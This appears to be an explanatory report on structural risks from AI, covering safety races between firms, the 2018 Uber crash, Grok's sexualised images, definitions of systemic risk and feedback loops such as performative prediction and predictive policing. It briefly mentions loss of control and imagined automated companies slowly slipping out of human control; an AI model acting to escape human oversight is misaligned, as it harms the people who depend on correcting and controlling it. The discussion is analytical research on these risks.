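# Structural Risks from AI: From Detection to Policy

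## Accidents, misuse and structural causes of harm

Structural risks from artificial intelligence (AI) are risks that arise mainly from incentives and interactions among many actors, so correcting one actor or system leaves most of the risk in place. The actors may be companies, governments, ordinary users or AI systems. Researchers usually discuss structural risks alongside two more familiar kinds, accidents and misuse.

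An accident risk is the risk that an AI system will cause harm by behaving in a way its makers did not intend. The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and hits someone. A misuse risk is the risk that a person will use an AI system for a harmful purpose, as when a fraudster imitates a real person's voice with synthetic audio to trick a victim into sending money. In both cases there is an obvious place to intervene. Engineers can make the car's software more robust, and the developer or the police can try to stop the fraudster.

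### The structural perspective

By 2019, most discussions of AI risk divided the subject into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division misses a great deal because it focuses on the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who abused the technology or the system that failed. Policy then focuses on that step too, with ethics guidelines for engineers and punishment for culprits. Their structural perspective assumes that in many situations the level of risk would hardly change if one agent behaved differently. They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which event set it off.

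Zwetsloot and Dafoe trace causes in two directions, one of which is that AI changes the situation in which people act. Nuclear deterrence, for instance, depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. AI that sifts large amounts of surveillance data might let a rival locate submarines and mobile missiles that used to be safe. A government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. The fighting that follows need not involve any AI system. They offered this as an illustration and left open how plausible it is.

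Structural conditions also affect how people build and use AI. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They worried that an oversensitive brake would make their car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure. The crash was an accident with partly structural causes, so the categories overlap, and classifying mixed cases requires explicit tests.

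Later work kept the idea but changed the wording. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence, uses a strict definition. A harm counts as structural only if it could not have been prevented just by changing one person's behavior or one system's alignment or safeguards. (Alignment is how well what a system pursues matches what people want from it.) The plan describes structural risks as a much bigger category than the others, in which each risk often needs its own approach, and its strategy concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

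*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups risks under three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic risks". It uses the last term for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society, and it covers two cases, effects on jobs and on human autonomy. Much of this is structural in the sense used here. However, "systemic risk" also has an older meaning, a risk to the working of a whole system, such as finance, and the EU AI Act gives the term a narrower legal meaning tied to general-purpose models that could do large-scale harm.

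*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision), describes the structural risks of agents as "mostly theoretical" so far. This judgement does not cover older uses of AI.

### Railway timetables in 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railways before the First World War to show that a technology can contribute to disaster while working exactly as designed. Most of the great powers relied on conscripts who had gone home after training. Calling them up meant moving men, horses and guns by train, on schedules that general staffs had spent years perfecting. According to the National Archives' *Timetable to mobilisation*, France's mobilisation involved nearly 3 million men and 4,278 trains, with no room to improvise once it began. Planners everywhere believed that whoever finished first could strike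 first, and might win before the enemy was ready. A government that mobilised as a precaution therefore gave its neighbours a reason to mobilise too, and left everyone less time to negotiate. Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's verdict that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", and also gives the rival view that the alliances caused the war and the railways were only a catalyst.

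Historians still dispute Taylor's reading. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues from newly available evidence that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, expected it to be long and bloody, and did not lose control of events. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, governments in the last days of the crisis put politics ahead of the advantages of a sudden strike. The French president, Raymond Poincaré, kept his troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no stray incident could make France look like the aggressor. Marc Trachtenberg, however, in his essay in Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues' *New Light on 1914?* (2017), accepts as largely correct the older argument that Russia's general mobilisation cut short a political process that might have ended in agreement. He adds that governments had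 begun to look for a settlement only because military preparations had made war a real danger.

If Lieber is right, 1914 is a poor example of a structural catastrophe, since a different choice in Berlin would have prevented the war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge the debate, but their claim is much weaker than Taylor's. They need only show that a working technology can shorten the time for decisions and make defence look like attack. The railways illustrate this mechanism clearly, but they are weak evidence of how often it decides events.

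### Why competing firms cut safety

Two terms from economics describe the mechanism more exactly. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. A failed brake could injure pedestrians and other drivers as well as the company's customers in the car. Unless courts or regulators make the company pay for injuries to people who aren't its customers, it will tend to spend too little on preventing them. A collective action problem is a situation in which all the parties would be better off if they all cooperated, yet each believes it is in its own interest not to.

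A small example with invented numbers combines the two. Firms A and B are building similar AI products, and each earns 10 if both test thoroughly. If only one firm cuts testing, it gets to market sooner and takes 5 from its rival. Each firm that cuts testing also damages trust in the technology, which lowers both firms' earnings by 3 each, and causes harm worth 4 to the public.

| | B tests thoroughly | B cuts testing |
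|---|---|---|
| **A tests thoroughly** | A 10, B 10, public 0 | A 2, B 12, public −4 |
| **A cuts testing** | A 12, B 2, public −4 | A 4, B 4, public −8 |

If B tests, A earns 10 by testing and 12 by cutting. If B cuts, A earns 2 by testing and 4 by cutting. A therefore gains 2 by cutting whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms cut and end up with 4 each when they could have had 10. Game theorists call this pattern the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the forum by Jervis and colleagues, Robert Jervis recalls that when he teaches it to new students, one will occasionally ask, "Who put the people in this situation?" That is the structural question, and replacing A's managers with scrupulous ones does not answer it. A would drop from 4 to 2, B would rise from 4 to 12, and the public would still bear half the harm. With ten firms, one firm's switch to testing would remove only a tenth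 of the harm.

Changing the payoffs does more. If the law charged each firm for the 4 in harm that its cut does to the public, cutting would lose the firm 2 instead of gaining it 2, and both firms would test and earn 10. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason that drug companies, for example, do not race to the bottom on safety is that regulation, liability and market forces already make them bear much of the cost of failure. They judged those forces weaker for AI in 2019, partly because buyers cannot easily tell how safe a system is and partly because the harm may be too diffuse to pin on one company. A collective action problem among firms can also benefit others, as a price war benefits customers.

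The trap also depends on how large the gains and losses are. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage from being first, and concede that latecomers often do better. In the example, if each cut reduced both firms' payoffs by 6 through lost trust instead of 3, neither firm would gain by cutting. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a much fuller model. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI while safety advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities pass the safety level, both firms face a chance of a disaster that would end their profits for good, and the chance tends to grow with the gap. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a state in which neither firm gains by changing course alone). When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but restraint is. In between, either can happen. Restraint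 is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before deploying them.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier AI so that safety research and institutions could catch up. An obvious obstacle is each firm's fear that its rivals will press ahead. In the model, however, the prospect of losing their own profits can hold firms back. A harm that is spread thinly over the public and doesn't reduce those profits would not give firms that motive, so the encouraging half of the result probably does not apply to the slower structural risks.

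There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants compete in pairs. In each round, players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the preregistered predictions, players were no more careful under the 90% ceiling than under the 60% one, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, the most robust predictor of choosing Unsafe was that the opponent had just done so. Players also seemed to choose Unsafe more often when they were behind, but the effect of race position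 was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Setbacks affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment provides evidence about competitive pressure but not about externalities.

### Safety frameworks, detection and accounting

AI developers manage severe risks mainly through safety frameworks, documents that set out which risks a developer tracks, what it measures and what it will do when a threshold is crossed. METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea in 2023, counted twelve companies with such a framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the twelve rely on capability thresholds. The developer generally starts by describing a route to severe harm, such as a novice making a known biological weapon with a model's help. It then states how capable a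 model would have to be to open that route, and tests its models against that level, typically before release and often during training. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards, such as better protection against theft and tighter limits on what users can get from it. Nine of the twelve frameworks also include conditions for halting deployment if the safeguards are not ready. The routes to harm that the frameworks most often cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Because a capability threshold measures what a single model can do, it does not measure the combined effect of many firms' decisions.

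Frameworks of this kind at least try to connect detecting a risk with accounting for it. Detection means gathering evidence that a risk exists or is growing. Accounting for a risk means giving a named body the duty and the means to act on a stated signal, then checking whether the action worked. Uber's car detected the pedestrian in time, but its emergency brake was off, so the detection changed nothing. On paper, a capability threshold for biological weapons comes close to accounting for the risk, because the test result is the signal and the developer must respond to it with new safeguards.

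That connection is much harder to find for structural risks. Bengio and colleagues report early signs of falling demand for junior workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. This detection is tentative, since they found no effect on overall employment, and publishing it does not oblige any company or ministry to respond. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed. Better monitoring would ease the dilemma, but somebody would still have to decide which measurement counts, what value should trigger action, and who must act. A firm that volunteers to go first may earn 2 while its rival earns 12, as in the table. The central question about structural risks from AI is how to get from detection to accounting under those conditions.

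## How to tell a structural risk from a technical failure

The usual way to tell a structural risk from a technical failure is to ask a counterfactual question: how much of the risk would remain if one agent had behaved better, or if engineers had repaired one system? If hardly any would remain, the fault lay with that agent or system, but if most would, the risk comes from a situation that many agents share. Zwetsloot and Dafoe built their structural perspective on this question, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* made it part of a definition.

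How much fixing one system reduces a harm depends on how concentrated the activity is and how easily it moves elsewhere. Suppose ten apps each make 100 abusive images a week, and one developer changes its app to refuse them. If the app's users give up, 900 images a week remain. If they make four-fifths of their images on the other apps instead, 980 remain, and the fix has achieved almost nothing. Now suppose a single app makes 910 of the 1,000 images. Fixing that app leaves 90 a week if its users give up, but 818 if they make four-fifths of their images elsewhere. Telling a structural risk from a technical failure therefore requires data on both concentration and movement, which often nobody has collected.

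### Uber, Grok and wrong answers

The 2018 Uber crash is harder to classify than short accounts of it suggest. In those accounts, engineers switched off emergency braking under competitive pressure, which sounds structural. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes failures in the software. The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a person. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk, and Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers. The software kept relabelling her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict her path.

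The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding the pedestrian would have taken harder braking than Uber's settings allowed. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, citing concerns about false alarms, and had deactivated Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking. The human operator, who was the last safeguard, was looking at her phone.

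The test concerns the risk of crashes rather than any one crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have avoided this crash or made it less severe, so better behaviour by one person would probably have been enough that night. But a different operator would have left the rest of the fleet with the same software. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber had 40 self-driving cars in Tempe, and its test vehicles had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in the previous year and a half, most of them minor. The NTSB also describes long lapses of attention as a typical effect of supervising automation, so other operators were prone to them too.

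Changing the company would have done much more. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's safety systems available again during automated driving, and the NTSB judged that this lowered the risk. But changing one company would have left every other firm testing in Arizona in the same situation. State bodies there had collected no safety information from self-driving companies, according to IEEE Spectrum.

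There is limited evidence that competitive pressure contributed to the Uber crash. *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* (Matousek and Bort) cites employees and internal documents for the claim that the unit turned off emergency braking partly to impress the new chief executive on a planned ride. That pressure came from inside one company, and a different chief executive might have removed it. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing causes, but not competition with rivals. The crash seems to have been mainly a technical and organisational failure, with structural causes contributing to an uncertain extent.

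Users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had it make sexualised images of people without their consent, including sexual images of children. The images spread on Musk's social network X, which has Grok built in. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this a "nearly perfect example" of what can happen when a company joins a model to a large platform. So many users took part that stopping any one of them would have made little difference. But one owner controls both the model and the platform, and making Grok refuse such requests would have prevented most of these images. The Grok case was therefore mainly misuse that one company's safeguards failed to prevent.

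The wider risk of "nudified" images is more structural. Hacker and colleagues point out that older and less advanced image models can make them too, so some users would have gone elsewhere if xAI had blocked such images. Many probably would not have, since a separate app would not give them X's audience. If xAI had loosened its safeguards to win users from stricter rivals, that would also be a structural cause, but the claim would need separate evidence.

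A model that simply gives wrong answers looks like the easiest of the three cases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls such failures "mistakes", meaning that the system does not know it will cause harm. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. The remedies are ordinary engineering practices, such as testing and staged deployment. Bengio and colleagues likewise classify fabricated information as a malfunction. Even a terrible error can remain an individual harm, and Hacker and colleagues describe ChatGPT's false claim connecting a Norwegian man to child murder in this way.

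Some argue that wrong answers become a systemic risk when plausible falsehoods circulate so widely that people stop trusting their sources, including evidence in court. Whether the risk is also structural depends on why the falsehoods circulate. If they all come from one model, its developer can fix most of the problem. If search engines and publishers all put out unchecked answers because their rivals do, one publisher that checks its answers makes little difference.

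Better models do not necessarily reduce the number of errors people accept without checking. Hacker and colleagues cite error rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both long superseded, but add that advanced models may present their errors more convincingly. Suppose people accept half of GPT-3.5's answers without checking, and four-fifths of GPT-4's. They would then accept 20 wrong answers per hundred from GPT-3.5 and about 23 from GPT-4.

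### A category or a way of looking?

Mixed verdicts like these have led some researchers to doubt that "structural" names a kind of risk. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), a forum post, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone argued that the word refers mainly to a way of examining any risk for the incentives behind it. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, because every risk can be examined this way. One can still ask how much changing incentives would reduce a given risk, compared with other measures.

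The post sorts risks into two overlapping groups, based on the two directions of causation that Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced. In the first group, for example, researchers who want recognition may publish models that other people use for misinformation. In the second, AI may give large companies cost advantages that lead to monopoly.

There is good evidence that the categories overlap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which sorts risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, reports that many of more than 1,600 documented AI risks do not fit cleanly into any one category. Google DeepMind warns in its plan that its four areas, misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive", but it uses them because they call for different remedies. That seems a sufficient reason to keep structural risk as a category even though its boundaries are unclear.

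Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, attacked the older division between accident and misuse. Krueger thinks that the large majority of existential risk from AI (roughly, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) is structural, like climate change. Krueger expects somewhat selfish people to accept a little risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Neither label fits this case, because "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm and "misuse" suggests that someone malicious wanted it.

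Several readers disagreed about the wording. Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as if no person or organisation was at fault. Steven Byrnes made a similar point about the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for which the official commission assigned plenty of blame. Krueger agreed that Shah had a point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when the incentives push them to be less careful.

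Much of this is a quarrel about connotations. A more substantial proposal is to grade fault as lawyers do. A comment under the *Clarifications* post lists five grades:

- intent
- oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect
- recklessness, where the person knows that there is a chance of harm
- negligence, where the person should have known
- accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know.

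The commenter thought this was a good categorisation. Evan Murphy, replying to Krueger, also suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness". Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who don't feel reckless at work would decide the warning was not about them. He also argued that everyone would start arguing about developers' psychology and lose sight of the AI itself.

The legal grades fit Krueger's typical case better than "accident" or "misuse" does. But they measure what a person knew, so they don't replace the counterfactual test, which measures what a change in that person would achieve. The NTSB doesn't assign fault or blame, but it could still identify changes that would have made Uber's cars safer. Two rivals that knowingly cut safety testing may both be reckless, yet reforming only one would leave much of the harm in place.

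In a later comment, the *Clarifications* author came to doubt the whole vocabulary, because things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, often all three, and it is unclear what calling a harm "mostly" due to incentives would mean. This is a fair warning about borderline cases. But a regulator with a small staff has to choose between requiring a fix to one model and changing the rules of a market, and even a rough estimate of how much risk each would remove helps with that choice.

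### Sorting by cause and by accountability

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) keeps structural risk as a category and divides it by what comes first. Antecedent structural causes are conditions that lead to an AI hazard. One is the norm of sharing software openly, which encourages developers to release powerful models whose safeguards others can remove with basic further training. Antecedent AI system causes start with the technology and affect society, as when recommendation algorithms gradually push people towards more extreme material. Deleterious feedback loops are cycles in which each side keeps making the other worse. For example, companies hurry to stay ahead, governments invest for fear of foreign rivals, and each gives the other a reason to speed up.

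The first two classes follow Clarke's earlier pair, and Kilian added the third. The third is awkward because Kilian also writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, and calls the sorting "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". Kilian concedes that structural risks "can be framed more clearly as a perspective". The classes are most useful as a reminder to look for causes in both directions.

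Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort by accountability. Their decision tree borrows from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a failure and branch through its possible causes until they have covered every possibility. The tree starts from a case in which AI technology leads to harm on the scale of a society, and then asks up to five questions:

1. Is one unified group, such as a company, primarily accountable for creating the technology? If not, the harm is Type 1, diffusion of responsibility.
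2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? If not, it is Type 2, "bigger than expected", like a research prototype that someone puts to an unforeseen use.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk to society? If not, it is Type 3, "worse than expected".
4. Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? If not, it is Type 4, wilful indifference.
5. Were they acting mainly for a state? If not, it is Type 5, criminal weaponisation. If so, it is Type 6, state weaponisation.

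Type 1 comes closest to structural risk. Critch and Russell's real example is the 2010 flash crash, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion from the value of the US stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage. Fixing one company's algorithm would probably have left most of the danger in place. They also imagine automated companies slowly slipping out of human control, which other writers discuss as gradual disempowerment.

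The tree covers every case, but Critch and Russell admit that this alone proves little, since one could also sort harms exhaustively by whether the day of the month was a prime number. The tree is particularly weak for structural risks because it identifies whom to hold accountable but not whether correcting that party alone would help. If three rival firms each sell a product they know to be harmful, each product has a unified creator who expects the harm without intending it, so each is Type 4. Yet if one firm withdrew, the other two might take its customers, so the counterfactual test is still needed.

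### Three meanings of "systemic risk"

Hacker and colleagues trace the older, financial meaning of "systemic risk". A 2010 EU regulation defines it as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously damage the internal market and the real economy. Kaufman and Scott's widely cited definition contrasts the breakdown of an entire system with breakdowns in its parts. Schwarcz adds a mechanism, in which one event sets off a chain of losses across institutions or markets. The classic case is a run on one bank that brings down others.

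Systemic risks, which Bengio and colleagues describe as coming from the widespread deployment of AI, can arise without a chain of failures. For example, jobs could gradually disappear even if every company and every model works normally.

Of the three definitions, the EU AI Act's is the narrowest because it ties systemic risk to the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of such models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from a model into the products that other firms build on it. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A code of practice for developers, published in July 2025, specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear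 weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

The same event can therefore be systemic in one document and not in another. Helping someone make a biological weapon falls under the first of the code's four systemic risks, but Bengio and colleagues classify it as malicious use. Falling demand for junior writers falls under their systemic risks but not the code's. A bank run that doesn't involve AI is systemic only in the financial sense.

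Hacker and colleagues find the Act's definition too narrow and propose four dimensions for judging whether a risk is systemic. They consider the scale and scope of the damage, and any collective harm beyond the sum of the harms to individuals, such as a general loss of trust in the courts. They also consider whether the harm may be irreversible, and whether complex connections let a failure spread in ways nobody can fully predict.

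*Structural Risks from AI: From Detection to Policy* distinguishes four levels at which structural risks arise. At the single-model level, many organisations depend on one model, so a bias in a leading language model can affect hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time. At the multi-model level, several models fail together because they share training data or designs, as when financial firms' models all react alike and amplify market swings. Grok on X is an example at the model-platform level. At the model-institution level, a police force might entrench past bias by letting a model that reflects it decide where to send officers.

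The first two levels show that a risk's reach doesn't determine whether it is structural. A flaw in a single dominant model may do damage everywhere, but its developer could also fix it everywhere, so the flaw is systemic but not structural. (The reasons everyone came to depend on one supplier may well be structural.) When many similar models fail together, repairing one doesn't stop the others from failing. A risk can also be structural without being systemic, as when two small firms push each other into skimping on tests of a product with few users.

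### A working definition

A risk is structural if it arises mainly from incentives and interactions among many actors, and if most of it would remain after the most effective change to any one actor or system, once the others had responded. The second condition is not enough on its own. If ten firms each have a software bug of equal severity, fixing one bug leaves nine-tenths of the combined risk. But these are still technical failures if the bugs are unrelated and can be fixed separately.

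The test's result also depends on who counts as an actor. A company should count as one actor, because its managers can change its software, staffing and supervision together. A government that sets rules for everyone should not count, because otherwise a risk would stop being structural as soon as one parliament could legislate against it. What counts as "most" is a matter of judgement, so in mixed cases it is better to describe what part of the risk would remain if one actor changed than to insist on a label.

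| Case | Most effective single change | What would remain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash, 2018 | Uber restores braking safeguards and supervises operators properly | Other firms' incentives and weak state oversight | Mainly technical and organisational failure |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | xAI makes Grok refuse | Other image tools and users willing to switch | Mainly misuse and poor safeguards, partly structural |
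| Wrong answers from one model | The developer improves the model | A lower rate of errors | Technical failure |
| Unchecked AI answers from many competing services | One service starts checking | Its rivals' unchecked answers | Structural |
| Flash crash, 2010 | One company repairs its algorithm | Interactions among the other algorithms | Structural |

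## Feedback loops between AI systems and society

When one actor changes its behaviour, others often respond in ways that affect that actor in turn. This is a feedback loop, a chain of causes in which an effect strengthens or weakens its own cause. The race between AI companies is a reinforcing loop, in which the effect amplifies the original change. A balancing loop counteracts the change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating because the room has warmed up.

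### Loop gain and delay

Loop gain is the size of the change that returns after one trip round a loop, divided by the change that started it. Suppose the initial change is 1 and the gain is 0.5. The first trip adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, and the total approaches 2. For any constant gain g between 0 and 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − g), so a gain of 0.9 gives 10. With a gain of 1.1, each trip adds more than the one before (1.1, then 1.21, then 1.33), so the total grows without limit. The amount added per trip doubles about every seven trips.

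| Gain | Total after 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 6.86 | 8.91 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 3.31 | 18.5 | 64.0 | no limit |

Small differences in gain matter most near 1. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the total from 2 to about 2.2, but raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20. At a gain of 1, the total grows without limit. These differences are hard to detect in the first few rounds. After two rounds, the totals for gains of 0.9 and 1.1 are 2.71 and 3.31, which an analyst with noisy data could easily confuse.

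Delay is the time that one trip around the loop takes. At a gain of 1.1, the change doubles in about seven weeks if each trip takes a week, but in about seven years if each trip takes a year because a company retrains its model annually. In a balancing loop, a long delay can cause overshooting. For example, someone who keeps turning up a shower because the hot water has not arrived yet will soon find it too hot and have to turn it down.

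No real quantity grows forever. A police department, for example, can't send more than all of its patrols to one district. As a loop approaches such a limit, its gain falls below 1 and the system settles, though it may settle at a very harmful level. Engineers call this saturation. Because the gain changes, a measurement taken at one moment can't simply be projected forward.

### Predictions that change what they predict

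A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's records will then seem to confirm its forecast, and the bank creates a feedback loop when it retrains its model on those records. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict.

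Let θ be the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and let D(θ) be the data that people generate once the bank uses that model. Each new model is the best fit to the previous model's D(θ), whereas ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining it on its own D(θ) gives the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

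ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. β limits how sharply the training signal can change when the data or the model changes, and γ measures how firmly the data determine one best model. The condition requires people's reactions to the model to be weak compared with how firmly the data determine that best model. The proof shows that after retraining, any two models are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as they were before. So εβ/γ is an upper limit on the loop gain, and the condition keeps it below 1. When εβ/γ is 1 or more, retraining may still settle, but in some cases it never does.

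One of their examples can be worked by hand. It has two groups of borrowers, one with a chance of default above one half and the other below one half by the same amount, called the tilt here. Without any forecast, the tilt would be 0.2, and each unit of tilt in the forecast adds 0.25 to the real tilt. A bank that starts by predicting no tilt observes 0.2. It then predicts 0.2 and observes 0.25, then predicts 0.25 and observes 0.2625. The forecasts approach 0.2/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.267, which is the loop gain formula again.

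A forecast of 0.4 has a smaller average error than any other, including the stable forecast. It exaggerates the difference between the groups, because the real tilt it produces is only 0.3, but its error is smallest because it makes outcomes more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. A developer who judges a model only by its accuracy after release may end up rewarding it for pushing people towards predictable behaviour.

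Performative predictions can also be self-defeating. If all drivers avoid a road because it is forecast to be busy, the forecast will be wrong, and a model retrained on that day's traffic may send everyone back the next day. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

Later work made convergence easier to guarantee, but a model that converges is not necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a problem in which methods that look for a stable model find the one with the highest possible error. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves convergence for a broad class of learning methods, those whose average performance eventually matches that of the best fixed choice. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, covers practical fixes such as penalising large changes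 from one model to the next. This work concerns whether retraining converges, and a bank's model could converge while still overcharging the same people every year.

The original theory also assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. Perdomo and colleagues tested the theory on a real credit dataset, but they programmed the borrowers' reactions themselves. If several banks change their models at once and borrowers learn from experience, the same model could have quite different effects five years apart.

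### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing programs use past crime records to decide where to send officers. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated one of them, PredPol, on drug crime in Oakland, California, and found that it kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained this with a model of one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls:

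1. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in area A, and each black ball for one in area B.
2. Every day the department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of the same colour.
4. The next day's draw uses the updated urn.

The officer never records anything in the area they didn't visit. If crime is equally common in both areas, the share of red balls settles at a value that depends on luck and on the starting balls. With one ball of each colour at the start, every long-run split of patrols is equally likely, so the department never learns that the areas have the same crime rate.

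Now suppose patrols find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the areas start with equal numbers of patrols, B produces 52.4% of the new records. B's share of new records is always slightly larger than its current share of patrols, so in the long run the department sends every patrol to B.

How quickly this happens depends on how long the department keeps its records. If each month's patrols follow only the previous month's records, the ratio of patrols in B to patrols in A grows by a factor of 1.1 a month, and B has nine-tenths of the patrols after about 23 months. If the department keeps every record forever, the old records slow the change so much that, ignoring chance, the number of records from A would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before B reached nine-tenths. The mathematical result is correct in both cases, but it is a practical concern only in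 the first.

Ensign and colleagues compared the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, 609 and 379, and estimated their true rates at 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Allocating patrols in proportion to these rates would send 56.7% of officers to the first district. In simulations of 1,000 days, in which old records gradually disappeared, their urn model moved towards sending all officers to the first district.

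Residents' crime reports don't depend on where officers go, so they weaken the loop. When reports and officers' discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives a long-run share of about 60% for the Oakland rates, which is wrong by only about three percentage points. This result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, and there is considerable evidence that they don't.

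The proposed fix is to discard some of the records. If 90% of patrols go to A and 10% go to B, the department discards the records of 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. In year-long simulations of PredPol with this change, its recommendations fluctuated around the correct split.

The model leaves out deterrence, a balancing loop in which patrols reduce the crime they are meant to detect. It also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that their fix may fail if this assumption is false. The model therefore proves that a runaway loop can happen, but doesn't show how often one happens in real departments. Such a loop wouldn't necessarily be a structural risk, since one department could stop it by changing how it uses its own records.

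### How people pick up an AI's bias

Experiments can measure how people respond to AI, which simulations have to assume. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53.1% of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65.3% of new groups.

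They then showed the network's answers to 50 new people. The newcomers chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time before this and 56.3% on average while working with the AI, rising to 61.4% in the last block of trials. These figures count the answers people gave before seeing the AI's answer to the same faces, so the newcomers had learned the bias and were not just copying. When other people took the network's place in the chain, the newcomers' bias did not increase significantly.

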